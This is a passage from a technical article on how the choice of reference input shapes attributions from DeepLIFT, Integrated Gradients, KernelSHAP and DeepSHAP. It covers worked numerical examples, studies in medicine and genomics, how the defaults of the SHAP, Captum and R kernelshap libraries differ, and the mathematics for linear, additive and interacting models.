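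The reference can matter as much as the method. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with somebody who has no income and a savings rating of 2, and therefore also scores 0. On the line from (0, 2) to (2, 1), income is the lower rating for the first two thirds and savings is the lower rating for the last third. Integrated Gradients therefore gives income 2 × ⅔ = 4/3. Savings falls by 1, so it gets −1 × ⅓ = −1/3.

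| Attributions to (income, savings) | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (0, 1) | (4/3, −1/3) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 1) | (4/3, −1/3) |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | (½, ½) | (4/3, −1/3) |
| Exact Shapley values | (½, ½) | (3/2, −½) |

In every row, savings counts in the applicant's favour in the first column and against them in the second. Both changes now push the ReLU's input upwards, so RevealCancel has no negative group to separate. It therefore gives the same result as Rescale and no longer matches the Shapley values.

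Rescale and Integrated Gradients agree here but can differ in other networks. For nonnegative inputs, $\max(0, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, \max(0, x_1 - 1) - x_2)$ always give the same output. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), Rescale gives (3/2, −½) for the version with one ReLU and (2, −1) for the version with two, because the same reference input produces different reference activations inside the two networks. Integrated Gradients gives (3/2, −½) for both because it uses only the gradients of the whole function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a basic requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, because two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function.

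Computers approximate the integral by adding up gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - r_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Completeness gives a simple check on the error. For the flat function above, with $x = 2$ and a reference of 0, the exact attribution is 1. Five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed at most a few hundred steps to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of $f(x) - f(r)$, and they advise adding steps if the sum isn't close enough. A highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

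Passing this check doesn't guarantee that each attribution is accurate, since errors in different features can cancel.

### Features that match the reference

Both methods multiply by $x_i - r_i$, so black pixels get zero attribution under a black reference, however large their gradients or multipliers are.

An all-black reference can hide what a model relies on to recognize handwritten digits. Shrikumar and colleagues used this reference with MNIST, a standard collection of digits drawn in white on black. They turned 8s into 3s and 6s by erasing the pixels that the attributions singled out. Turning a 3 into an 8 would instead require filling the gaps on its left side with white. Those gaps distinguish a 3 from an 8, but their attributions are zero because they are black, like the reference.

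Users can check whether a zero comes from such a match by repeating the explanation with a reference that has a different value there.

### What the methods' designers advised

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They expect the answer to depend on knowledge of the field. For MNIST, they chose an all-black reference because black is the background of every image.

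DNA has no blank letter, so they tried two other references. A network usually receives each position as four numbers, one for each of A, C, G and T, where the letter present is 1 and the rest are 0. One reference instead used the letters' background frequencies, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, at every position. No real sequence looks like this, but every letter differs from it, so no position automatically gets a score of zero.

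The other approach was to shuffle the sequence's letters several times and average the attributions over the shuffled copies. Shuffling keeps the sequence's composition, which the user doesn't want explained, and destroys the order of the letters, which contains the binding patterns. With the frequencies above, about 26% of positions in a shuffled copy would match the original by chance and get an attribution of zero, which is one reason to average over several copies. When they shuffle, some users also preserve how often each pair of letters occurs side by side.

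The supplement to the DeepLIFT paper uses colour photographs from CIFAR-10 to compare a black reference with a blurred copy of the input. The outlines of objects stand out under the blurred reference. The black reference gives more confusing results, possibly because the network also responds to colour, and every pixel's colour differs from black. The blurred copy keeps most of the colour, so it differs from the input mainly at edges. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to compute a good reference from the data.

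For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference where the output is near zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the output and can be read without mentioning the reference. In one of their examples, a network predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and the reference sets all the molecule's features to zero. They report that pairs of bonded atoms account for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. These percentages would be hard to interpret if the reference itself had a substantial score.

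They add that the reference should contain no signal, as well as giving a near-zero output. Somebody could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the reference for explaining a picture of an elephant, the attributions could reflect peculiarities of the altered photograph. They recommend a black image for object recognition and note that an image of pure noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

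For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, recommends a reference in which all the word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network) are zero. This reference isn't a valid input, because no word has an all-zero vector. The paper recommends it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero can stand for a word with no importance.

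Which references give an output near zero depends on which output the user explains. Sundararajan and colleagues mean a probability. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the logit, the number that the final layer converts into a probability, because probabilities level off near 1. In their example, a feature that raises the logit from 0 to 50 is credited with 0.5 of the probability, but when two features add 100 each, each is credited with only 0.25. In a two-class model, a logit of zero is a probability of 0.5, so the advice to choose a reference with an output near zero leads to a probability near 0.5 if the user explains the logit, and near 0 if the user explains the probability.

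### Two recent choices in medicine

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) tested how much the reference matters for recordings of brain activity (EEGs). They trained a network on EEGs from 140 adults, half of whom had moderate to severe depression. The network classified two-second segments from 19 electrodes, and averaging over each person's segments gave the right diagnosis for 91% of participants.

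They ran Integrated Gradients with 100 steps on 4,000 correctly classified segments, using two references. One was a signal of all zeros, which represents a complete absence of activity. The other was random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which keeps the general statistical properties of an EEG but removes its patterns over time. They report that the electrode rankings agreed closely between references, with fairly little variation in the top one, three and five electrodes. They conclude that the main patterns were reasonably stable.

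In their results section, they call the alternative to zero "subject-specific local baselines", which doesn't match the noise reference in their methods section, so it isn't clear what they compared. If it was noise, the agreement is less reassuring, because they had already standardised each electrode's signal. An all-zero input is then a flat line at the average, and the noise varies around that same average. For a linear model, the two references would give the same attributions on average.

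They also averaged the attributions' absolute values over time, segments and people before ranking the electrodes. This could remove much of the variation that the choice of reference causes in a single segment. The finding supports using either reference to rank electrodes across a group, but not to explain one patient's diagnosis.

In the same study, Šarčević and Frid ran DeepSHAP with 40 random training segments as its background. Its rankings had correlations of only 0.36 to 0.44 with those of the other methods, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients reached 0.93 with Grad-CAM, which uses no reference. Šarčević and Frid attribute the gap to the methods' different assumptions. But DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients also used different references, and the study did not test these two possible causes separately.

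In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) chose a reference that contrasts with the input instead of one that represents the absence of features. They explain networks that look for cancer in scanned tissue slides. The scans are so large that software cuts them into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The reference is therefore also made of lists of numbers, and a list of zeros doesn't correspond to black or blank tissue.

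Vu and colleagues reject zeros as a reference because zeros may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data and may have an unintended meaning. They reject the dataset's average because it is biased towards the most common class. Random patches may come from the same class as the slide, in which case the comparison misses the difference between the classes. They instead use patches from the opposite class, so they compare a slide with a tumour to tissue from 30 slides without one.

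This fits the question a pathologist is likely to ask, which is what makes the tissue look cancerous rather than healthy. Healthy tissue should also get a low tumour score, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for a reference, although it is full of signal. The choice is less obvious with several classes. Two of the study's three datasets distinguish between types of cancer, where the "opposite" of one cancer is another cancer.

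The study doesn't test the opposite-class reference against the references it rejects, since all the methods that needed a reference used the same one. Some of its results suggest that the reference barely helped ordinary Integrated Gradients. The test started with patches from the opposite class, replaced them with the slide's own patches in order of attribution, and scored how soon the classifier gave the right answer. On breast cancer slides, Integrated Gradients scored 0.891 with one classifier and 0.962 with another, while plain gradients, which use no reference, scored 0.893 and 0.961. For one type of kidney cancer, Integrated Gradients scored 0.093 with the first classifier, against 0.092 for a control that gave every patch the same score.

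Vu and colleagues' own method did better in most of these tests, reaching 0.950 and 0.965 on the breast cancer slides. However, it explains a different quantity, the squared distance between the network's outputs for the slide and for the reference:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \lVert f(x) - f(r)\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ gives the logits for all the classes. A positive attribution means a feature moved the outputs away from their values at the reference, whether towards cancer or another class. Changing the reference changes both the function being explained and the starting point, so these attributions aren't on the same scale as those from Integrated Gradients.

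### Averaging over data

Expected gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the single reference with a distribution. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, describe it as averaging Integrated Gradients over references drawn from a chosen distribution, typically that of the data:

$$\phi_i = E_{r \sim D}\left[(x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right]$$

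In the lender's example, averaging over the two reference people gives income (0 + 4/3)/2 = ⅔ and savings (1 − 1/3)/2 = ⅓.

The user no longer has to decide which input represents absence but still has to choose $D$, just as a DeepSHAP user has to choose a background sample. Vu and colleagues' objection to random patches also applies to using the training data as $D$, because many references may belong to the same class as the input.

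Expected gradients also follows a straight line from each reference to the input. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the network probably wasn't trained on such images. KernelSHAP's hybrid inputs have much the same problem. Drawing references from real data doesn't prevent this, because only the endpoints of each line are real.

### Defining the reference by the prediction

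FRInGe, from Martino and Tschiatschek, uses as its reference a prediction that gives every class the same probability. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, that is 0.1% each. The method searches for a reference image by changing the original photograph until the network makes this prediction, so the user doesn't supply one.

The method first plots a path between the two predictions. It takes the square root of each probability, which turns each prediction into a point on a sphere, and then follows the shortest arc between the points. For example, the halfway point between a two-class prediction of 90% and 10% and one of 50% and 50% is about 72% and 28%, whereas simple averaging would give 70% and 30%. Martino and Tschiatschek choose this geometry because it is the only one, apart from its overall scale, that meets a standard statistical condition, so the user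 has no setting to adjust.

The method then places waypoints along the route. At each one, it alters the image to move the network's prediction towards the next waypoint, limiting how much the prediction and the pixels can change per step. To get a pixel's attribution, it multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that pixel and adds up the results. A black pixel can receive a nonzero attribution if these steps change it.

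Many images could produce an undecided prediction, including some that look almost identical to the original, like the doctored microscope. Martino and Tschiatschek cite such imperceptible changes as a reason to add two smoothness penalties that discourage speckled alterations. Without the penalties, the method did worse on most of their measures.

They compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. Its clearest advantage was on a score for how closely the sizes of the attributions track the network's confidence as the test restores blurred pixels. FRInGe had the highest average score among the external methods on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.443. On two common tests that consider only how the attributions rank, a method that works by blurring did best, perhaps because the tests also use blur. Small changes to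 the input altered FRInGe's attributions less than those of Integrated Gradients on two networks and more on four.

FRInGe assumes that equal probabilities mean no information, which is less obvious for a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that other target predictions, such as a tie between two particular classes, may suit other problems, so the user can still choose what to compare against.

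The search may also stop before the prediction is fully undecided. The attributions then add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and for the image the search reached, and that image depends on the step limits and smoothness penalties. Tightening the limit on pixel changes typically made the sum more accurate but left the prediction further from its target. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned these settings separately for each network, and say that data other than images would need different penalties and separate validation. Two people who agree on the undecided prediction can therefore get different reference images and different attributions.

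## Who sets the reference in the papers and in the software

According to Haug and colleagues (2021), Lundberg and Lee fixed the reference for KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP by filling in absent features from the training distribution, whereas the DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients papers left the choice to the user, apart from suggesting zero for images.

None of the four methods fully specifies its reference. Lundberg and Lee prescribe an expectation over data as the reference, but they don't specify whose data. The software nearly reverses which methods leave the choice to the user. The SHAP library, which Lundberg started, requires users to supply background data for KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP. Captum, Meta's library for explaining PyTorch networks, uses a reference of zero for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients unless the user chooses another.

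### What the papers prescribe

Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output in their equations but don't say which cases to average over. They do mention the training dataset when they describe an earlier method, Shapley sampling values, which fills in absent features with samples from it. Their own marginal approximation follows that method, so Haug and colleagues' reading is reasonable. But a lender who accepts it still has to choose between all past applicants, last year's applicants and those who repaid. All three groups give a valid expectation over data, and the attributions can differ from group to group.

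The 2017 KernelSHAP paper leaves even the kind of reference partly open. Lundberg and Lee derive the method from LIME and treat LIME's way of removing features as equivalent to substituting the mean. But they describe LIME as removing a word from a text by setting its count to zero, and a patch of an image by replacing it with the average of the neighbouring pixels. Zero is close to a word's mean count only if the word is rare, and the neighbouring pixels come from the image itself, not from a dataset. Someone following the paper quite closely could therefore use a zero reference for text and something like a blurred one for images.

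The other half of the division is more accurate. It omits much of the designers' advice, such as choosing a reference for Integrated Gradients that gives a model output near zero, but users of either method can ignore that advice.

*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* lists the SHAP methods with DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, without distinguishing between them, as methods whose quality depends on a baseline that the user must choose carefully. This describes actual use more accurately than the distinction does. Haug and colleagues partly concede this, since they note that every open-source package lets users set the baseline, and they tested the SHAP methods with several references because some applications may need a different one.

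### One name, several KernelSHAPs

As of May 2026, KernelExplainer, the SHAP library's implementation of KernelSHAP, has no default reference, so users have to pass it background data. SHAP's developers suggest the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. They also note that using an all-zero background is equivalent to setting missing features to zero. Users can therefore choose a reference unrelated to an expectation over data, even in the library that comes closest to the 2017 paper.

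The developers don't recommend a number of background cases for KernelExplainer, but a warning may influence what users choose. In *Shapley Additive Explanations*, the guide to InterpretML's version of KernelSHAP, an example uses all 455 training cases from a breast cancer dataset as the background. The software displays a warning that this could be slow, with a suggestion to use a sample or a k-means summary instead. The warning is about speed, but a user who follows it also changes the reference.

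In Captum's *KernelShap*, the reference is optional and defaults to zero for every feature, according to the June 2026 documentation. The function accepts only one reference per input, so users can't pass it a background sample.

The R package kernelshap has a third default. Background data has been optional there too since version 0.7.0, released in August 2024. According to the release notes from ModelOriented, the group that hosts the package, if the user is explaining at least 50 cases, the package draws 200 background cases at random from them. The reference for each case then depends on the other cases in the batch. If a lender explains last month's refusals together, the package compares each refused applicant with other refused applicants.

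The lender's model from the discussion of KernelSHAP shows how far apart these versions can be. It gives 100 points for a steady job and a home, 50 for the job alone and 0 otherwise. The applicant has both, and the data records each feature as 1 for yes and 0 for no. These are the exact Shapley values for each reference:

| Software and reference | Job | Home | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, default of zero | 75 | 25 | 100 |
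| Captum, default of zero, after standardising both columns | 43.75 | 18.75 | 62.5 |
| SHAP library, with the ten past applicants as background | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| R package, default, in a batch of 300 applicants who all have a job and a home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows satisfy completeness, and an author could report any of them as "KernelSHAP values".

In the first row, zero means an applicant with no job and no home. The job adds 50 points if it comes before the home and 100 if it comes after, an average of 75. In the second row, the lender has shifted each column to a mean of zero before training an equivalent model, so Captum's reference of zero stands for the average applicant. Similarly, developers often standardise the pixel values of photographs before training, and a reference of zero is then the average colour instead of black.

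Captum and the SHAP library can reproduce each other's results. A SHAP user can pass a single background case of zeros and get 75 and 25. A Captum user can run KernelShap against each of the ten past applicants separately and average the results to get 40 and 15. Capital One's *Module ablation.pytorch_explanations*, which runs Captum's methods with the references that Haug and colleagues studied, notes that a sample of references needs averaging. It lists only Captum's DeepSHAP function as sample-based. The mathematics is the same, so the disagreement comes from the defaults and from what each function accepts.

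The SHAP library and Captum can give different attributions even with the same reference, because other defaults differ too. For a model with 20 features, the SHAP library samples 2,088 masks per prediction by default. Captum's code uses 25, including the full and empty masks, although the accompanying description gives the default as 50. With 25 or more features, Captum's regression therefore has more unknowns than data points unless the user raises the number of masks.

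Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP library's KernelExplainer has by default selected ten features for its regression, so in a model with 100 features at least 90 get an attribution of zero. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that these features match the reference or that the model ignores them.

### DeepSHAP needs a sample, but of what?

DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's function for DeepSHAP, also requires background data from the user. In documentation from May 2026, SHAP's developers advise using 100 or 1,000 random cases rather than the whole training set, which would take too much computation. They say 100 cases give a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one.

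That judgement is about the model's expected output, which is only the starting point for the attributions. Suppose a model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 across the population. The mean over 100 random cases will typically be off by about 0.02, and the mean over 1,000 by about 0.006. This standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The developers say this of the variance, which is in fact inversely proportional to the number of cases. A small error in the mean doesn't guarantee that individual attributions are equally stable. Researchers also haven't settled on 100 cases, and Yuan and colleagues note that other studies have used backgrounds of different sizes.

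Captum calls its version of DeepSHAP *DeepLiftShap*. The September 2025 documentation lists the reference as a required argument and recommends more than one. As of June 2026, passing a single reference causes an error, with a message that suggests using DeepLIFT instead. The documentation's example leaves the references out, so anyone who copies it will also get an error. Requiring references is inconvenient, but probably better than a silent default.

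Two references are enough to pass the code's check. The check prevents people from calling a one-reference explanation DeepSHAP, but it does little to ensure a good sample. In the example above, the mean over two random cases would typically be off by 0.14.

The SHAP library allows a single reference. According to the notes that accompany DeepLIFT's original code, DeepExplainer performs the same calculation as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule for the types of network in the DeepLIFT paper. On these networks, a user who passes DeepExplainer one background case is therefore running DeepLIFT with that case as the reference.

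The references don't have to come from a dataset either. Captum's users can pass a function that generates them from the input being explained, and Avanti Shrikumar, DeepLIFT's first author, added a similar option to DeepExplainer. This suits genomics, where researchers often compare a DNA sequence with shuffled copies of itself. By default, *deep_lift_shap* in the genomics library tangermeme compares each sequence with 20 shuffled copies that preserve how often each pair of letters occurs side by side.

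When the references are shuffled copies of the sequence, the attributions show what the order of its letters contributes. Lundberg and Lee's definition would instead suggest attributions that show how the sequence differs from a typical one in the training data. Shuffled copies may well be the better choice for DNA, but a reader can't infer from "used DeepSHAP" that a study's reference was a set of real cases.

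### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients start from zero

The DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients papers leave the reference to the user, but these two methods are the easiest to run without choosing one. Captum's *DeepLift* (June 2026) and Captum's *Integrated Gradients* (September 2026) both use zero if the user doesn't pass a reference, and both accept one reference per input. Both methods require a baseline, or reference, as Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* (a summary table from February 2026) indicates, but because the functions supply a default, a user can produce attributions without knowing that a reference exists.

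A reference of zero follows the designers' advice for some inputs, such as white digits on a black background or word vectors, but not for others. In the housing example, where a code of 0 means "owns a home", the default compares every applicant with a home owner. The model's output at zero may also be far from zero, which the completeness check won't reveal. Running the model once on the reference will show this, and Shrikumar recommends doing so in the notes to the original DeepLIFT code.

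As of November 2025, those notes describe finding the best reference as an open problem. Shrikumar's rule of thumb is that a reference should keep the properties the user doesn't care about and scramble the ones the user does care about. The code accepts an optional list of references, one for each input. The introductory example doesn't include any, so even here a beginner can get scores without choosing a reference.

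Few people starting out with DeepLIFT now are likely to use this code. Shrikumar tested it with versions of Keras and TensorFlow from around 2019, and she refers people whose networks it doesn't support to the SHAP library, Captum or a third package. Captum's DeepLift uses a reference of zero by default, while SHAP's DeepExplainer requires users to supply background data as the reference.

To average Integrated Gradients over a background sample, Captum users can run it once per reference and average the results, or use GradientShap, a separate function that estimates expected gradients. GradientShap picks references at random from the sample and takes the gradient at a random point between each one and the input. It also adds random noise to the input, so its results won't exactly match an average of separate runs.

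The table compares what the papers prescribe with how the software behaved between September 2025 and September 2026, except for the R package, whose default dates from August 2024.

| Method | What the paper prescribes | What happens if the user supplies no reference | What the user still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | An expectation over data, with no population or sample size | SHAP requires background data. Captum uses zero. The R package samples 200 of the cases being explained, if there are at least 50. | Which population to use and how many cases. In Captum, also whether to run it against several references and average. |
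| DeepSHAP | The average input, as an expectation over data | SHAP requires background data. Captum requires at least two references. | Which population to use, or whether to generate references from the input, and how many. SHAP's developers advise 100 or 1,000. |
| DeepLIFT | The user's choice, based on what the user wants to compare the input with | Captum uses zero. The original code also runs without one. | Whether zero makes sense for the data, and whether to average over several references. |
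| Integrated Gradients | The user's choice, with an output near zero and no signal. The paper suggests black for images and zero vectors for text. | Captum uses zero. | Whether zero makes sense for the data, and whether the model's output there is near zero. |

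## What the mathematics says about changing the reference

The effect of a new reference on an explanation depends on how the model combines its features. If the model adds up a separate amount for each feature, each feature's attribution shifts by the same amount for every input. If features interact, the shift differs from input to input, and two methods that agree under one reference can disagree under another.

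### Linear models

Write a linear model as $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. With a single reference, as noted earlier, all four methods give

$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

Switching feature $i$ from its reference value to its input value changes the output by this amount whatever values the other features have, so every feature order in the Shapley calculation gives the same answer. The gradient and DeepLIFT's multiplier are both $w_i$ everywhere.

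Replacing $r$ with another reference $r'$ changes the attribution by $w_i(r_i - r'_i)$. This amount doesn't contain $x$, so it is the same for every input. The table shows the attributions to wages and savings in the lender's model, 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings, for two applicants.

| Applicant (wages, savings) | Reference (25, 50) | Reference (55, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 35) | (+25, −10) | (−25, +10) |
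| (58, 56) | (+55, +4) | (+5, +24) |

Changing the reference lowers the attribution to wages by 50 points and raises the attribution to savings by 20 for both applicants. This can change how features rank within one input. For the applicant in the lower row, wages matter most under one reference and savings under the other. But comparisons of one feature across inputs stay the same. The gap between the two applicants' wages attributions is 30 points in both columns, and the old and new attributions to a given feature have a correlation of 1.

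Changing the reference can also change overall importance rankings that average the absolute values of the attributions, a common way to summarise many explanations. For example, three applicants have wages and savings of (25, 50), (40, 35) and (55, 20). When the reference is their mean, (40, 35), the average absolute attribution is 16.7 for wages and 6.7 for savings. When the reference is (40, 0), it is still 16.7 for wages but 23.3 for savings. Ranking features by the standard deviation of their attributions avoids this problem, because the standard deviation is the same under both references.

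For a linear model, a background sample affects the attributions only through its mean. Lundberg and Lee state this result as $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, but they print the starting value $\phi_0$ as $b$. Completeness requires the starting value to be the mean output, $b + \sum_j w_j E[x_j]$. In the lender's model $b$ is 0, so for an applicant with average wages and savings, both attributions and the printed starting value would be zero, although the model's output is 90. The attributions are correct, and the printed starting value is also correct if every feature has a mean of zero.

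Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) regard the factor $x_i - r_i$ as a source of bias in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, because a constant reference favours features whose values are far from it. They recommend references that differ from the input by a similar amount in every feature.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that helps to assess Deng and colleagues' advice. Somebody puts $100,000 into an investment that returns $1.05 per dollar and $1,000 into one that returns $10 per dollar, and ends up with $115,000. With a reference of zero, the attributions are $105,000 and $10,000. With a reference that has $100 less in each investment, as the advice would suggest, they are $105 and $1,000.

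The ranking reverses because attributions from the zero reference show where the money came from, while those from the nearby reference show where another $100 would earn the most. In a linear model, the nearby reference also gives every investor the same attributions, however much each has invested. In this case, the "bias" that Deng and colleagues describe is the part of the explanation that is specific to the investor.

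They also suggest averaging over references made by adding small random noise to the input. If the noise has a mean of zero, every feature of a linear model gets an attribution of zero, because the references average to the input.

### Additive models

An additive model can bend but doesn't combine features:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

Integrated Gradients integrates the slope of $g_i$ from $r_i$ to $x_i$, which gives $g_i(x_i) - g_i(r_i)$. The Shapley value is the same, because switching feature $i$ from $r_i$ to $x_i$ changes the output by this amount regardless of the order in which features are switched. Changing the reference again shifts each feature's attribution by a constant, so the conclusions about linear models also hold here.

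Theorems from Deng and colleagues explain why the two methods agree here. If $f$ is written as a sum of powers and products of the features' differences from the reference, both methods give each feature all the terms that involve it alone. They differ only in how they divide terms that involve several features, and an additive model has no such terms. For example, with a zero reference, Integrated Gradients divides $x_1^2 x_2$ in proportion to the powers, giving ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives half to each.

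However, the mean input can no longer replace the background sample. Suppose a model adds $(s - 5)^2$ points of risk for a blood sugar of $s$, and two background patients have readings of 4 and 6. A patient with a reading of 8 gets 9 points and each background patient gets 1, so the attribution is 8. With the mean reading of 5 as the reference, the attribution is 9. This one-point difference is the same for every patient, so it doesn't affect comparisons between patients.

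DeepLIFT gives the same attributions if each feature has its own part of the network, but not always otherwise. For nonnegative inputs, the following network simply outputs $x_1$, because the last two terms cancel:

$$x_1 + \max(0,\, \max(0, x_1 - 1) - x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$$

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule attributes 3.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$, although $x_2$ has no effect on the output. The cause is the difference described earlier between the one-ReLU and two-ReLU versions of the same function.

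### Models with interactions

The product $x_1 x_2$ is the simplest model with an interaction. Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley value both give

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - r_1)(x_2 + r_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 (x_2 - r_2)(x_1 + r_1)$$

Changing the reference from (0, 0) to (2, 0) lowers $\phi_1$ by $x_2$, which varies between inputs. For the inputs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), the attributions to $x_1$ are ½, 1 and 1½ under the old reference and −½, −1 and −1½ under the new one. The change reverses the ranking of the three inputs by their attribution to $x_1$, and the correlation between the two sets of attributions is −1.

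Although this is an extreme case, chosen to isolate the interaction, it shows that comparisons across inputs are safe only to the extent that a model is additive. Users of a deep network can't assume that it is.

### A network on which the methods sometimes agree

A network with two layers of ReLUs is enough to make the methods disagree, but only under some references. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max\bigl(0,\; x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - 1) - 1\bigr)$$

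and the input (2, 2). The inner ReLU outputs 1 and the outer one outputs 2. With the reference (0, 0), both ReLUs receive −1 and output 0, so each method has 2 points to divide.

Integrated Gradients follows the line through (1, 1). Both ReLUs are off and the gradients are zero until that point, after which both ReLUs are on and both gradients are 1. Each feature increases by 1 over the rest of the line, so the attributions are (1, 1).

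Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the inner ReLU's multiplier is ½ because its input rises by 2 and its output by 1. The outer ReLU's multiplier is ⅔ because its input rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and its output by 2. Therefore $x_1$ gets 2 × ⅔ = 4/3 and $x_2$ gets 2 × ½ × ⅔ = ⅔. DeepSHAP does the same calculation when this reference is its only background case.

KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values when it is run with every possible mask. Setting $x_1$ to 2 raises the output by 1 if $x_1$ is changed first and by 2 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3/2. Setting $x_2$ to 2 raises the output by 0 if $x_2$ is changed first and by 1 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is 1/2.

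At the reference (2, 1), the output is 1 and only $x_2$ differs from the input. Completeness therefore means that every method gives the same attributions, (0, 1). The table also shows the results for a background sample made up of both references and for the mean of that sample.

| Reference | Output there | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT (Rescale) or DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP (all masks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
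| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | (4/3, ⅔) | (3/2, ½) |
| (2, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Background of (0, 0) and (2, 1), averaged | ½ | (½, 1) | (⅔, 5/6) | (¾, ¾) |
| Mean of the background, (1, ½) | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The methods agree when the reference is (1, ½) because all the inputs they use between it and (2, 2) have $x_1 \ge 1$, and the network is additive in that region. The outer ReLU's input can't be negative there, so the formula reduces to $x_1 - 1 + \max(0, x_2 - 1)$. Some of the inputs that the methods use between (0, 0) and (2, 2) lie outside this region.

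With the mean reference, the methods agree exactly on this network. With the background sample, Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ twice as much as $x_1$, while KernelSHAP gives them equal amounts. Somebody who compared the methods using only the mean reference could easily conclude, wrongly, that the choice of method doesn't matter for this network.

The bottom two rows show that a mean input can't replace the sample. Using the mean changes the total from 1½ to 2 and makes the attributions equal, whereas Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP both give $x_2$ the larger attribution when run on the sample. Unlike in the additive case, the error varies with the input, so it doesn't cancel when inputs are compared. The 2017 form of DeepSHAP, as Chen and colleagues interpret it, would produce the bottom row, and their averaged version would produce the row above it.

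Sarpong and Commey write in their 2026 survey that DeepSHAP is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed reference. The (0, 0) row is a counterexample, since DeepSHAP gives (4/3, 2/3) and the exact Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2). DeepSHAP can be inexact even with a single ReLU. For the earlier example $3\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, it gave (2, 1) against the reference (0, 0), while the exact values are (3/2, 3/2).

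Lundberg and Lee made a weaker claim, since they call the step that chains the components' exact values together a "linear approximation". The survey's statement holds if each ReLU stays either on or off across the reference, the input and the inputs that mix features from both, because the network is then linear for this calculation.

Chaining exact values also makes the result depend on how the network groups its operations. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) and a reference of zero. DeepSHAP's approach gives (¼, ¼, ½) if the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, and (½, ¼, ¼) if it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. The Shapley values for the whole function are ⅓ each.

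### How the methods are related

The Shapley calculation switches each feature from its reference value to its input value in a single jump, while Integrated Gradients moves all the features together along a straight line. Sundararajan and Najmi split each feature's move into $m$ equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. As $m$ grows, most random orders of the steps advance the features almost evenly, so their paths approach the straight line, and for smooth functions the result approaches Integrated Gradients. In the two-layer network with the reference (0, 0), $x_1$ gets 3/2 with one jump, 7/6 with two steps and 1 under Integrated Gradients.

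The Rescale rule is closer to Integrated Gradients. Deng and colleagues prove that the two give the same attributions within any one layer, which makes Rescale a layer-by-layer version of Integrated Gradients. The two therefore agree under every reference when the network is a single layer of ReLUs followed by a weighted sum. This is why they matched for both reference people in the earlier example, where the score was based on the lower of two ratings.

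With more layers, Rescale and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions, because Rescale uses only each unit's starting and final values. In the two-layer network, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 0 over the first half of the line from the reference to the input, and from 0 to 2 over the second half, so the unit is on for half the line. Rescale treats the rise from −1 to 2 as steady, and with a steady rise the unit would be on for two thirds of the line.

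A reference of zero removes this difference in ReLU networks without biases, the constants that networks usually add to each unit's input. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule then reduces to gradient times input. This happens because every unit has a reference value of zero, and the average slope of a ReLU between 0 and $z$ equals its slope at $z$.

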